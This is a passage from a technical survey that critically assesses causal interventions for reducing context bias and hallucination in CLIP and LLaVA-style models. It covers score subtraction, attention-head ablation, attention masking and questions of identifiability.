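C(x, z_m) = αC(x) + (1 − α)f(z_m),

with α between 0.5 and 0.7. The new contexts come from one of three sources:

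- photographs from Places, a collection of scenes, with 50 pictures from each of 16 or so categories;
- context-only embeddings of other pictures in the same batch;
- 400 descriptions written by a language model, such as "A misty floodplain near a gravel path on a rainy day", which CLIP's text network turns into vectors.

A filter prefers contexts that resemble neither the object nor the original background. For each mixture, Peng and colleagues again subtract κ times the score of the new context alone, and then average over all M contexts. The final score is

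(1 − λ)·TDE(i, c) + λ·(1/M) Σ_m TDE(C(x, z_m), c),

with λ usually between 0.6 and 0.8. To save computation, only the five classes with the highest initial scores get the second term.

Suppose the picture shows a landbird in front of a lake, and take κ = 1, α = 0.6 and λ = 0.7. These scores are invented, and the calculation leaves out the rescaling of vectors to length 1:

| | Landbird | Waterbird |
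|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 24 | 26 |
| Context-only embedding | 18 | 22 |
| **Total direct effect** | **6** | **4** |
| Object-only embedding | 25 | 22 |
| New forest alone | 19 | 17 |
| New lake alone | 17 | 21 |
| Object mixed with forest, minus forest | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Object mixed with lake, minus lake | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| **Average over new contexts** | **4.2** | **1.8** |
| **Final score** | **4.74** | **2.46** |

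CLIP alone would answer "waterbird". After the first subtraction "landbird" is ahead, and the recombined contexts increase its lead.

The recombination simulates very little, although Peng and colleagues describe it as simulating an intervention and justify it by back-door adjustment. The score is an inner product, so the score of a mixture is a mixture of the two scores. The average over new contexts then simplifies to α times the gap between the object's score and the contexts' average score, here 0.6 × (25 − 18) = 4.2. Rescaling changes the weights but adds no information. CLIP never processes a picture of the bird in a forest, so the calculation can't show how it would respond to one. The new contexts mainly supply a correction to each class, based on how high that class scores for such scenes in general.

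### Results on birds, cars and people

On Waterbirds, the method raised the worst-group accuracy of one CLIP model, ViT-B/32, from 34.55% to 79.16% with contexts from scene photographs. These are its accuracies in each group, in percent:

| Group | CLIP | Scene photographs | Batch | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 88.5 | 79.2 | 87.3 | 90.6 |
| Landbird on water | 34.6 | 80.7 | 79.0 | 82.9 |
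| Waterbird on land | 59.0 | 79.9 | 71.8 | 65.7 |
| Waterbird on water | 94.4 | 80.4 | 83.5 | 79.9 |
| All test images | 64.9 | 80.0 | 81.9 | 83.7 |

Moving landbirds from land to water originally lowered accuracy by 54 points, and moving waterbirds from water to land lowered it by 35. With scene photographs, both differences shrink to less than two points. A fixed correction in favour of one class could not shrink both, because it would raise accuracy for one bird type and lower it for the other.

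The improvement came with lower accuracy on familiar pairs, although Peng and colleagues say that the method maintains or improves it. With scene photographs, accuracy fell by 9 points for landbirds on land and by 14 for waterbirds on water. Much the same happened in larger models, although worst-group accuracy rose in all of them. In ViT-H/14, the largest, CLIP recognised 68.9% of waterbirds on water and 41.3% of those on land before the method was applied, and 63.4% and 73.7% afterwards, so the usual background had become a disadvantage. In three of the four models, the worst group with scene photographs was now a familiar pair.

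UrbanCars is a similar test in which a city or country car appears with a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The results are less convincing here. The "corrected" rows use text contexts:

| Model | Familiar scene | Unfamiliar background | Unfamiliar second object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 82.0 | 37.2 | 70.0 |
| ViT-B/16, corrected | 89.6 | 48.0 | 78.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 80.4 | 32.8 | 73.6 |
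| ViT-L/14, corrected | 88.4 | 36.0 | 73.6 |

Accuracy rose, but on unfamiliar backgrounds it stayed below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes. In ViT-L/14, the accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds grew from 47.6 to 52.4 points, so the method did not make that model less dependent on the background.

The third test, COCO-GB, uses photographs of men and women. With text contexts, ViT-B/16's accuracy rose from 85.6% to 91.8% for women and fell from 91.8% to 91.0% for men. This nearly closes the gap between the two groups, but a general shift towards answering "woman" could have a similar effect. One would have to compare pictures of women in different surroundings to know whether the context mattered less.

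In ablations, removing any one part of the method lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds, sometimes only slightly. With ViT-B/32 and scene photographs, the full method scored 79.96% and the three reduced versions scored 75.70%, 76.10% and 79.92%, all far above the original model's 64.88%. Replacing the contexts with filtered random vectors gave 65.19%. With ViT-B/16, random vectors reduced accuracy from 77.2% to 59.9%. The contents of the pool clearly matter, but random vectors are a weak control, and contexts unrelated to the test, such as kitchens and offices, would be a stricter one.

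Peng and colleagues also knew a good deal about the test when they chose the contexts. They picked the scene categories by hand after looking at each dataset. Their list for Waterbirds includes lakes, bamboo forest and broadleaf forest, and the Waterbirds backgrounds come from the same kinds of scene in the same collection. The batch contexts come from other test pictures, so they use the same photographs. Only the text contexts don't use these photographs. They also give large gains, but Peng and colleagues prompted the language model for the full range of environments in the dataset.

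The choice of coefficients raises a similar concern. The paper plots accuracy against κ, λ and M on Waterbirds itself, and for text contexts the chosen M ranges from 90 to 270 depending on the model. Peng and colleagues describe no separate images for choosing these values, and they report the best round of each experiment without error bars. The gains on Waterbirds are too large to come from tuning alone, but the exact figures are probably too high. A user without labelled examples of unusual pairings would have to guess the settings.

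### Naming the context in the caption

*PerceptionCLIP* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) takes the opposite approach, inferring the context from the picture and then classifying the object given that context. For a bird in front of a lake, one might compare the scores for "a landbird on water" and "a waterbird on water". Both captions mention the water, so the lake should raise both scores by a similar amount, and the difference between them should depend mainly on the bird.

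Peng and colleagues treat naming the context as equivalent to intervening on it and say that it blocks the path from context to answer. But when the context is water, for example, the image embedding still encodes the water. Whether its influence cancels depends on how the text network combines "waterbird" with "water", and that network learned from the same captions as the rest of CLIP. In their examples, a precise description of the scene corrected the answer, a vague one helped only partly, and a wrong one could introduce new mistakes. *PerceptionCLIP* acknowledges this sensitivity to wording and reduces it by using many descriptions.

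In Peng and colleagues' tests, subtracting the context usually gave higher accuracy than naming it, but not always. On Waterbirds, naming the context raised the worst-group accuracy of ViT-B/32 from 34.6% to 57.3% with coarse descriptions and to 46.1% with finer ones. With ViT-H/14, finer descriptions reached 66.8%, compared with 45.0% for coarse ones and 63.4% for subtraction with scene photographs. On UrbanCars, coarse descriptions gave ViT-L/14 an accuracy of 45.6% on unfamiliar backgrounds, compared with 36.0% for the best version of subtraction.

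### Adding directions to hidden states

Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Treble Counterfactual VLMs*, extend the idea to generative models. They suspect that a model hallucinates when the picture or the text affects the answer on its own, without the two being properly combined. In their graph, picture v and text t each have a direct arrow to the answer and another route through their combination F(t, v). They define the direct effect of the picture as

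Y(t, v, F(t, v)) − Y(t, v*, F(t, v*)),

where v* is an altered picture.

The formula from Li and colleagues gives the picture's total effect rather than its direct effect, because F changes along with the picture. Niu and colleagues hold the combined term fixed when they calculate the direct effect. The total effect includes the route through F that Li and colleagues want to keep, so subtracting it in full would remove everything the picture contributes.

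In practice, Li and colleagues record how the image features of 50 sample pictures change when random masks cover parts of each picture. They reduce these changes to a single direction with principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the data vary most. They find a second direction by comparing correct captions with hallucinated ones, and a third by comparing a black picture with no picture. At each layer, they add 0.9 times the first direction to the image features and 0.9 times the other two to the text features.

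As printed, the second direction runs from correct captions towards hallucinated ones, so adding it should make hallucination worse. However, principal component analysis does not determine the sign of a direction, and the code may use the opposite sign. The directions are also the same for every input, so a picture of a park and one of a kitchen get the same adjustment. A total direct effect would instead subtract the influence of each input's own context.

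On POPE's adversarial questions, the method raised the F1 score of LLaVA-1.5 from 76.5 to 82.9 and that of InstructBLIP from 75.2 to 79.2. Most of this gain came from missing fewer of the objects that were present, rather than from hallucinating fewer absent ones. LLaVA-1.5 found 87.3% of the present objects, up from 76.8%. Its precision and recall imply that it still wrongly reported about 23% of the absent objects, compared with 24% before.

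On the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench, the share of LLaVA-1.5's answers that contained a hallucination fell from 64.6% to 45.8% with 50 sample pictures, the best result. With 100 pictures the share was 50.0%, although more samples should give a better estimate of a real effect. The difference is only four answers, so it could be noise, but Li and colleagues seem to have chosen the sample size using the same questions on which they report the improvement.

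### Subtracting the original model

*Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* subtracts the predictions of one model from those of another. It fine-tunes LLaVA-1.5 to use an object detector's output and assumes that the result is a mixture of an ideal model and the original one:

P(fine-tuned) = γ·P(ideal) + (1 − γ)·P(original).

Solving for the ideal model gives

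P(ideal) = (1 + α)·P(fine-tuned) − α·P(original), where α = (1 − γ)/γ.

The paper uses α = 1.5 for writing text and α = 0.1 for POPE. These values imply that the same fine-tuned model is 40% ideal when it writes a caption and 91% ideal when it answers yes or no. The formula can also produce negative probabilities. If the original model gives "fork" a probability of 0.30 and the fine-tuned one 0.10, then with α = 1.5 the ideal probability is 0.25 − 0.45 = −0.20. The program avoids this by combining raw scores instead, but the mixture assumption does not justify that step. The experiments also feed the detector's probabilities straight into the network instead of sampling possible sets of objects, so they do not compute the average over sets that the theory requires.

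The method nevertheless worked well on captions. These are the percentages of captions that mention an absent object, and of mentioned objects that are absent:

| Version | Captions | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.6 | 9.9 |
| Fine-tuned model alone | 10.8 | 5.4 |
| Subtraction without the detector's output | 18.1 | 6.9 |
| Full method | 5.3 | 3.4 |

Fine-tuning with the detector's output accounts for most of the improvement, and subtraction then halves the share of faulty captions. Some of the gain may come from shorter captions, since in several of the paper's examples the corrected caption is one sentence where LLaVA wrote two or three. The table doesn't show how many real objects the captions still mention.

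On POPE's adversarial questions, the F1 score rose only from 80.8 to 81.2. A simpler variant, which puts the detector's findings in the prompt without fine-tuning, reached 85.8. It was more sensitive to detector errors and less reliable for captions, but its higher score suggests that the new information about the picture matters more than the causal formula.

The paper's example of a hallucination also fits this explanation. LLaVA described two benches in a picture of a skateboarder, but the picture contained no benches. A simple classifier, trained to predict from LLaVA's hidden states which objects it would mention, already gave "bench" a high probability at some of the image tokens. The image tokens come before the prompt and the answer, so at least part of the error arose before LLaVA began its answer. Blocking the influence of earlier words could not have removed that part.

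### When should context be subtracted?

The results of all these methods depend on the scale of the scores. Suppose class A has a raw score of 4 for the whole picture and 2 for the context, and class B has 1 and 0. Subtracting raw scores gives 2 for A and 1 for B, which favours A. If a sigmoid first turns the scores into probabilities, the differences are about 0.10 for A and 0.23 for B, which favours B. Peng and colleagues justify switching from probabilities to raw scores by saying that the sigmoid preserves order, but it preserves the order of individual scores, not of the differences between them.

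They also depend on what replaces the missing object. A vector of zeros, an average feature, a black image and a selection of background patches may all give different scores, and none of them is a photograph of the same place without the object. Waterbirds was made by pasting birds onto existing photographs, so one could check the background patches by running CLIP on the original photograph without the bird and comparing the result with the context-only embedding.

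Subtracting the context score can make a prediction worse, even when that score is exact. Suppose CLIP scores a photograph of a distant duck on a lake at 20 for "landbird" and 23 for "waterbird", and scores the lake alone at 18 and 22. CLIP's original answer is correct, but subtraction leaves 2 for "landbird" and 1 for "waterbird", so the answer becomes wrong because it now depends on faint evidence from a few blurred pixels. Bomatter and colleagues' recogniser handles such cases better, because it gives context more weight when the object is unclear. A subtraction method could vary κ in the same way, using a small value for the distant duck and a larger one for a bird in plain view. But the right value would also depend on whether birds and backgrounds go together in the pictures that people will actually give the model, which can't be determined from a single photograph.

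## What do interventions on attention heads and hidden states show?

Editing a photograph can show that a model relies on a lawn, but not where in the network the lawn becomes evidence for a frisbee. To find out, researchers keep the photograph unchanged and overwrite part of the network's internal state. In the causal graph, they set a computed feature such as Ẑ instead of changing the grass Z. This is easiest in CLIP, because its image embedding is a sum that researchers can split into separate terms. In generative models, later layers process the changed state, so the results are harder to interpret.

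### An embedding as a sum of heads and patches

CLIP's image network is often a vision transformer. It divides the picture into patches, represents each one as a vector called a token, and adds a *class token*, which gathers information for the final embedding. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total, so the class token ends up as

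E = z⁰ + Σ_l MSA_l + Σ_l MLP_l,

where z⁰ is its starting value, and MSA_l and MLP_l are what the attention block and the MLP add in layer l.

An attention block contains several *heads*, each with its own attention weights. Its output is a sum over heads h and tokens i:

MSA_l = Σ_h Σ_i a_i W z_i.

Here z_i is token i as it enters the layer, a_i is the weight that head h gives it, and W is a matrix that belongs to the head. CLIP's score splits into the same terms. Peng and colleagues add up the terms for each patch to separate object from background. Adding up the terms for each head instead gives that head's direct contribution to the score.

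Mean ablation fixes a head's output at its average, so the output no longer varies with the image. Suppose one head responds to the bird and another to the background. The numbers below are each head's contribution to the "landbird" score minus its contribution to the "waterbird" score. For the background head, this difference averages zero over the dataset.

| Picture | Bird head | Background head | Total | Total after ablating the background head |
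|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on water | +3 | −4 | −1 | +3 |
| Landbird on land | +3 | +4 | +7 | +3 |
| Distant landbird on land | −0.5 | +4 | +3.5 | −0.5 |

Ablation corrects the first picture but spoils the third, where the background was the only useful evidence. The choice of dataset can also matter. If three-quarters of its pictures showed land, the background head would average +2, and ablation would push every picture towards "landbird" by 2.

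A head in an early layer also affects heads in later layers. Replacing its term in the final sum leaves that indirect influence in place, so this kind of ablation tests only the head's direct contribution.

### Labelling heads with words

Yossi Gandelsman, Alexei Efros and Jacob Steinhardt (2023) described CLIP's attention heads in words by matching what each head represents to a set of text statements. A person can then read the statements, decide which heads represent the background, and remove those heads. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) object in *Debiasing CLIP* that this takes a lot of manual work and that the statements are often inconclusive.

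Removing the heads does help on Waterbirds. In tests by Peng and colleagues, it raised the worst-group accuracy of four CLIP models by between 4 and 23 percentage points. On UrbanCars, they found a considerable cost. These are the results for ViT-B/16, in percent:

| | Familiar scene | Unfamiliar background | Unfamiliar second object |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 82.0 | 37.2 | 70.0 |
| Background heads removed | 58.0 | 50.8 | 52.8 |

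The accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds shrank from 44.8 points to 7.2, but the altered model does little better on either than the 50% expected from random guessing between city cars and country cars. The smaller gap alone therefore doesn't show that the intervention succeeded.

Peng and colleagues blame the disruption of the network's architecture. The removed heads may have carried information about the cars as well as the backgrounds. CLIP may also have barely been able to tell the two kinds of car apart even before the heads were removed, and relied mostly on the background. Testing the original and altered models on cars against a plain grey background would help distinguish these explanations.

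### Finding heads from the model's mistakes

Yeo and colleagues' own method, Locate-Then-Correct, finds the heads without anyone having to interpret them. It uses pictures of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. When CLIP misclassifies one of these, the heads that respond to the background have probably outweighed those that respond to the bird, and the reverse is probably true when it classifies one correctly.

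For each picture, the method finds the head that contributes most to one class over the other. It then works out how often each head comes top among the wrong answers and among the right ones, and subtracts:

spurious score = share of wrong answers − share of right answers.

A head that ranks first in 40% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones scores 0.3. It counts as spurious if its score exceeds 1 divided by the number of heads that ever rank first. Subtracting the wrong-answer share from the right-answer share instead identifies *target heads*, which favour the correct bird.

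This reasoning works only if the contributions are measured towards the answer CLIP gave, but one line of the paper describes measuring them towards the correct answer. In a misclassified picture, that would pick out the head that contributed most to the correct answer.

Yeo and colleagues mean-ablate the spurious heads and strengthen the target heads. For the second step, they ask GPT-4o for visual differences between the classes and embed the descriptions with CLIP's text network. The difference between two descriptions gives a direction u, which they scale to length 1. They then change a target head's output z to

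z + u⟨z, u⟩,

which doubles the part of z that lies along u. Oddly, the example that they print is "water background" against "land background". A direction like that would strengthen the very cue that the ablation is meant to remove.

These are the results on Waterbirds, in percent. The method requires identifying which pictures are mismatched, and the last row uses CLIP's background predictions for this instead of labels.

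| Method | ViT-B/16, worst group | ViT-B/16, average | ViT-L/14, worst group | ViT-L/14, average | ViT-H/14, worst group | ViT-H/14, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 49.7 | 72.1 | 44.5 | 72.3 | 50.3 | 69.5 |
| Heads labelled with text | 62.3 | 76.7 | 61.8 | 78.5 | 58.7 | 71.5 |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 73.3 | 74.6 | 74.6 | 84.1 | 71.3 | 74.9 |
| Locate-Then-Correct, guessed backgrounds | 61.8 | 72.0 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 73.7 | 77.4 |

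The large gains come from strengthening the target heads and ablating the spurious ones at the same time. When Yeo and colleagues tested each change separately, strengthening helped substantially more than ablation. Applying both changes to randomly chosen heads worked poorly, so the choice of heads matters. Still, much of the improvement seems to come from giving more weight to the bird, which is not evidence about what the ablated heads contained.

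They also reused the spurious heads from Waterbirds on the hard set of CounterAnimals. Accuracy rose by 0.4, 0.2 and 1.1 points in the three models. Perhaps the heads matter mainly for birds on water and land. The room for improvement may also have been small, since Agarwal and colleagues attributed only a small part of CLIP's extra errors on that set to the background.

### Gender and occupation

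Yeo and colleagues studied gender using generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations. They used 25 occupations to locate the heads and the other 152 for testing, measuring the difference in CLIP's accuracy between men and women in each occupation. In ViT-B/16, the average difference fell from 16.3 points to 9.4. In the ten occupations with the largest differences, it fell from 74.0 to 10.0.

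The second result is less impressive than it looks. The researchers chose those ten occupations because the original model did badly on them, and some extreme differences would probably shrink after almost any change to the model. Across all occupations, an older method that adjusts only the caption embeddings did about as well, reducing the average difference to 10.2.

A retrieval test gives cleaner evidence because it uses only mean ablation and draws its photographs from a different collection. CLIP ranks faces for captions such as "a photo of an evil person", and a skew score measures how far the top 1,000 results are from an equal split of men and women. Ablating the heads found with the occupation pictures lowered this score from 31.3 to 16.8 in ViT-B/16. For a single caption, that would be roughly a change from 68% of one gender to 59%. The score fell less in the larger models, from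 30.1 to 26.2 and from 13.3 to 12.0.

### Heads that link background and class

Yeo and colleagues tested whether a spurious head represents the water itself or the association between water and waterbirds. They had CLIP classify the background instead of the bird, then looked for the heads that contributed most. The top head was in a different layer from the top spurious head in the bird task. Ablating the heads found in the background task damaged background recognition much more than ablating the spurious heads from the bird task did.

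They then used captions that name both the class and the background, such as "A photo of a landbird on ocean". Ablating the original spurious heads lowered accuracy only a little. They conclude that these heads encode the association between background and class, and that other heads encode the background itself. In the gender experiments, the two sets of heads were the same.

If this is right, one could repair CLIP by ablating the association, leaving a model that still recognises a lake but no longer treats it as evidence of a waterbird. However, accuracy might also fall only slightly because several heads carry the same background information. Removing one of them would then have little effect on accuracy, whatever it represented.

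As further evidence, Yeo and colleagues calculated how much each word in a caption contributes to the caption's match with a set of heads. The target heads responded mainly to words about the bird, the background heads to words about the habitat, and the association heads to both. But a head that only mixed bird and habitat would give the same result. To isolate an association, one could show CLIP the same bird on water and on land, then check whether ablating the head removes the difference between the two bird scores while leaving CLIP able to name the background.

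### Changing attention in a generative model

In a generative model, the equivalent question is often whether the next word depends too much on the text and too little on the picture. *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures this in each layer by dividing the average attention weight on an image token by the average weight on a text token. Words that name objects absent from the picture tend to have low ratios.

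In their graph, the picture and a "visual prior" both affect visual attention, which affects the answer. The prompt and a "language prior" likewise affect the answer through textual attention. Since nobody can set the priors directly, Yu and colleagues intervene on attention. They run the model in two ways:

- with more attention to the image and less to the text;
- with less attention to the image and more to the text.

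If p₁ and p₂ are the resulting probabilities for the next word, the final prediction is

softmax[(1 + λ) log p₁ − λ log p₂],

with λ = 0.2. A word loses ground if it is more probable when the model relies on text. For LLaVA-1.5, the basic adjustment is 40% for image tokens and 50% for text tokens. The method is supposed to strengthen this in any layer where the ratio is low. As printed, the formula does the reverse, because it adds a negative number to the adjustment when the ratio falls below the threshold. The code may differ.

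They tested the method on 500 MS-COCO pictures, comparing it with ordinary decoding by beam search:

| Model | Captions with an absent object (%) | Mentioned objects that are absent (%) | Caption length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 48.6 → 26.2 | 16.2 → 8.1 | 105.3 → 98.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 33.0 → 21.2 | 8.7 → 6.2 | 77.8 → 73.6 |
| Shikra | 53.8 → 29.3 | 17.4 → 9.7 | 116.2 → 108.2 |

These reductions are too large for slightly shorter captions to explain. The figures are the best of 20 runs, so a typical run would probably do somewhat worse. An earlier method that changes attention by a fixed amount reached 31.8% on LLaVA-1.5, so much of the improvement does not depend on Yu and colleagues' additions.

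It is less clear that the method deals with priors as the graph suggests. Yu and colleagues write the change as do(A = A*) and say it isolates attention from upstream biases. Setting attention to a fixed value would do that, but they calculate the new weights by scaling the model's existing weights, so whatever shaped the old weights still shapes the new ones.

A prior can also affect the output through parts of the network other than attention. Attention weights determine how much each token counts, while other parts determine what it contributes and which word follows. The tendency to complete "catch a" with "frisbee" could come from any of these parts.

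Separating attention to the image from attention to the text does not separate the target from its context. Grass is part of the image, so a model that attends more to the image may also attend more to the grass. The method should therefore help most when earlier words suggest the absent object, and less when the grass suggests it.

### Does masking a connection remove a cause?

A *mask* goes further than reweighting by setting chosen attention weights to zero. *ViD*, the method for reducing gender bias that treats masks as deleted arrows, compares five masking patterns. In the recommended one, text tokens receive information from image tokens but not the other way round. The table shows the results for LLaVA on 5,000 pictures with equal numbers of men and women. Higher scores are meant to be better, and the score excludes answers that don't mention gender.

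| Allowed attention | Score | Answers that mention gender (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.927 | 100 |
| Within the image only | 0.9995 | 9.3 |
| Within the text only | 0.999 | 4.9 |
| Image to text | 0.991 | 95.8 |
| Text to image | 0.999 | 0.2 |
| Both directions | 0.994 | 90.4 |

The model hardly ever mentions gender under the patterns with the best scores, so the score means little without the last column. The paper treats high scores as good, but its formula gives an answer 0 points for the right gender and 1 for the wrong one. The two values are presumably swapped.

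If so, the score is the share of gendered answers that are correct, and we can count the missing answers as failures. The recommended pattern then still does much better than the ordinary model in the main LLaVA tests on MS-COCO (about 0.91 against 0.67) and slightly better on FACET, the source of the pictures in the table (0.95 against 0.93). It does worse on FairFace, a collection of faces (0.93 against 0.97).

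Masking a connection does not remove a cause that has other routes to the answer, and the equations behind *ViD* include such routes. In them, an unobserved confounder U affects the model's internal representation Z and also affects the answer directly:

Z = g(V, W, U), answer = h(Z, U, ε),

where V and W are the visual and language variables. Masking the attention from W to Z leaves both of U's direct effects intact. The proof in the appendix says that the mask removes the effect of U on Z when it suppresses attention from image to text, but the recommended pattern keeps that attention.

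The mask may not block much of the prompt's influence. In models like LLaVA, a token can attend only to earlier tokens, and the image normally comes before the question and answer. The image tokens therefore receive no information from the question or answer even without the mask.

The paper appropriately calls its graph a "conceptual heuristic", not a formally identified causal model. On that reading, the experiments support the narrower finding that some ways of restricting attention change how LLaVA describes people. They don't establish whether the model has stopped using context. Testing that would require showing it the same person in different surroundings, with and without the mask.

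### States that no picture produces

Any intervention inside a network can create a state that no real input would produce. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a circle. Suppose the network represents each picture of a class as a point within a circle of radius r, centred on the origin. One picture is at (r, 0) and another at (0, r). Combining the first picture's first coordinate with the second picture's second coordinate gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than the furthest natural picture of that class.

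They prove that swapping coordinates in this way eventually leaves the natural region unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also find such departures in language models using several common methods, including the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features.

Moving a hidden state outside its natural region does not always matter. If the next layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 leaves the layer's output unchanged, because W(h + v) = Wh. A change can also be harmless if the rest of the network uses only the sign of a feature and the sign stays the same. Such a change could still mislead someone studying the individual weights inside the layer.

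A harmful case can look like a success. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three hidden units, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The network answers "A" if the three outputs add up to more than zero. Natural examples of class A have the states (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates only u₁, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates only u₂. Natural examples of class B have the states (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate nothing.

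Now suppose a researcher estimates the direction that represents class A by subtracting the average state for B from the average state for A, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the answer changes to "A". But u₁ and u₂ are both zero. The change comes entirely from u₃, which no natural example activates, so the experiment only appears to confirm how the network recognises class A.

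The damage may also stay hidden until something else changes. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context value to the network. With the edited state, the network outputs "A" when the context value is below 0.75 and "C" when it is higher. Without the edit, no context value below 1 would produce "C". A researcher who tested only low values would think the edit had worked as intended.

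This danger is smaller for Locate-Then-Correct, which changes terms in CLIP's final sum. No later attention block or MLP processes the result, so the change cannot activate hidden units downstream. Averaging a head's outputs for a water picture and a land picture may still give the head an unnatural value, but the effect on the score is easy to calculate. Reweighting or masking attention in LLaVA is riskier because every later layer receives the altered state.

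Grant and colleagues offer a partial remedy for methods that learn which part of a state to swap. They add a penalty that keeps each edited state close to the average of natural states with the intended combination of values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the edited states more natural without making the interventions less accurate. They caution that this reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

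For contextual cues, the remedy also requires natural examples of the unusual combination. Editing a waterbird picture from water to land would require the average hidden state for waterbirds on land, and the Waterbirds training set has only 56 such pictures. If a combination never occurs, there is no natural state to use as a target, which is the same positivity problem that adjustment has.

### Can a network match any causal graph?

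Some researchers try to find a whole causal graph inside a network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory for this. Under that theory, a simple causal model describes a network if interventions on one correspond to interventions on the other. For example, to test whether part of a hidden state represents the background, researchers run the network on two pictures and swap that part between the runs. If that part represents the background, the network's answer should change exactly as the causal model predicts. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps for which the prediction is correct.

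The background is unlikely to have its own set of neurons, so researchers first transform the hidden state h with an invertible function φ, called an *alignment map*. They then swap part of φ(h) and transform the result back. They usually restrict φ to linear functions, such as rotations, and train it to make the swaps succeed while keeping the network fixed.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction the test is uninformative. Under fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different hidden states, some alignment map will perfectly match any given network to any given algorithm. Intuitively, a flexible enough map can act as a lookup table. It can identify the input from the hidden state, calculate the algorithm's variables itself, and select whichever state makes the network give the required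 answer.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues support this. In one task, a language model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. With a flexible map, they reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% on an untrained model with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that cannot do the task. As training progressed, though, simpler maps became sufficient, so the complexity of the map may be informative even when perfect accuracy is not.

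Suppose a classifier relies entirely on water, and we study it with pictures in which waterbirds are always on water and landbirds always on land. A flexible map could then make the classifier appear to recognise the birds. Head ablation is much less likely to mislead us this way, because the heads are fixed parts of the network and we don't train a map to find them. Choosing among many heads can still cause some overfitting, so results on new occupations or new photographs are stronger evidence.

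One reply to Sutter and colleagues' result is to allow only linear maps. They agree that this avoids the result, but they point out that it assumes networks store information linearly, and they cite evidence that some do not. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that the clear non-linear examples come from small networks trained on special tasks. At the time, no pretrained large language model was known to represent a causal variable non-linearly. The paper also argues that the choice of which maps to allow depends on the role representations play in the explanation, so it cannot be made on accuracy alone.

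*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also fail, because some of them link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one experiment, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations were less prone to this, but they failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible map. Similarly, a "bird" direction found in CLIP with a linear map could be a habitat direction, especially if nearly all the waterbirds used to find it were on water.

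## Can learned features be identified with the concept and context in the graph?

A causal graph can have one node for the frisbee and another for the grass, but a trained network represents each picture as a list of several hundred unlabeled numbers. A direction in that list that tracks the frisbee in test pictures may also partly track the grass. Identifiability theory studies whether training would find the right features given unlimited data. For training on images and captions, the best results show that a model can separate what an image and its caption share from what they don't, which is a different division from the one between target and context.

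### What it means to identify a latent variable

A latent variable is one that nobody observes directly. It is *identifiable* if the data and assumptions determine it, usually up to some stated ambiguity.

Suppose X and Z measure how much frisbee and how much grass a scene contains, and are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Then (X + Z)/√2 and (X − Z)/√2 are also independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. A model built on the second pair can fit a collection of pictures exactly as well as one built on the first, so we cannot determine from the pictures alone which pair to call "frisbee" and "grass".

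A weaker goal is to recover a group of variables together. If c is the group and ĉ the features that the network computes, then c is *block-identified* when

ĉ = h(c)

for some invertible function h. The features then contain everything about the group and nothing else, but they may mix its members. If c = (X, Z), the features (X + Z, X − Z) count as a success. We can get X and Z back by adding and subtracting, although neither number is the frisbee.

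### What images and captions share

A caption is a second view of the same scene, and it can resolve some of this ambiguity. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, divide the latent variables behind an image-caption pair into content c, style s, and the parts m₁ and m₂ that belong only to the image or only to the caption:

image = f₁(c, s, m₁)
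caption = f₂(c, s̃, m₂).

Content is identical in the image and the caption. Style may differ, so the caption has its own version, s̃. Content may affect style, but m₁ and m₂ are independent of everything else.

The theorem needs several assumptions. The functions f₁ and f₂ must be smooth and invertible, so an image determines all of its latent variables. Each style variable must have some chance of changing between image and caption. All the latent variables must be continuous, with positive density. The encoders must output exactly as many numbers as there are content variables.

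The image encoder g₁ and text encoder g₂ minimise

E‖g₁(image) − g₂(caption)‖ − ½[H(g₁(image)) + H(g₂(caption))],

where H is entropy, which is larger when the outputs are more spread out. The first term pulls the two vectors of each pair together. The entropy terms prevent the encoders from giving every picture the same vector. Daunhawer and colleagues conclude that any smooth encoders that reach the minimum block-identify the content, so that g₁(image) = h₁(c) and g₂(caption) = h₂(c).

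Most of the proof is intuitive. At the minimum of the loss, the image's vector and the caption's vector agree for every pair. If g₁ depended on camera noise, for example, changing the noise would change the image's vector but not the caption's, and the two would disagree. The same argument rules out style, which sometimes changes between image and caption, so g₁ can depend only on content.

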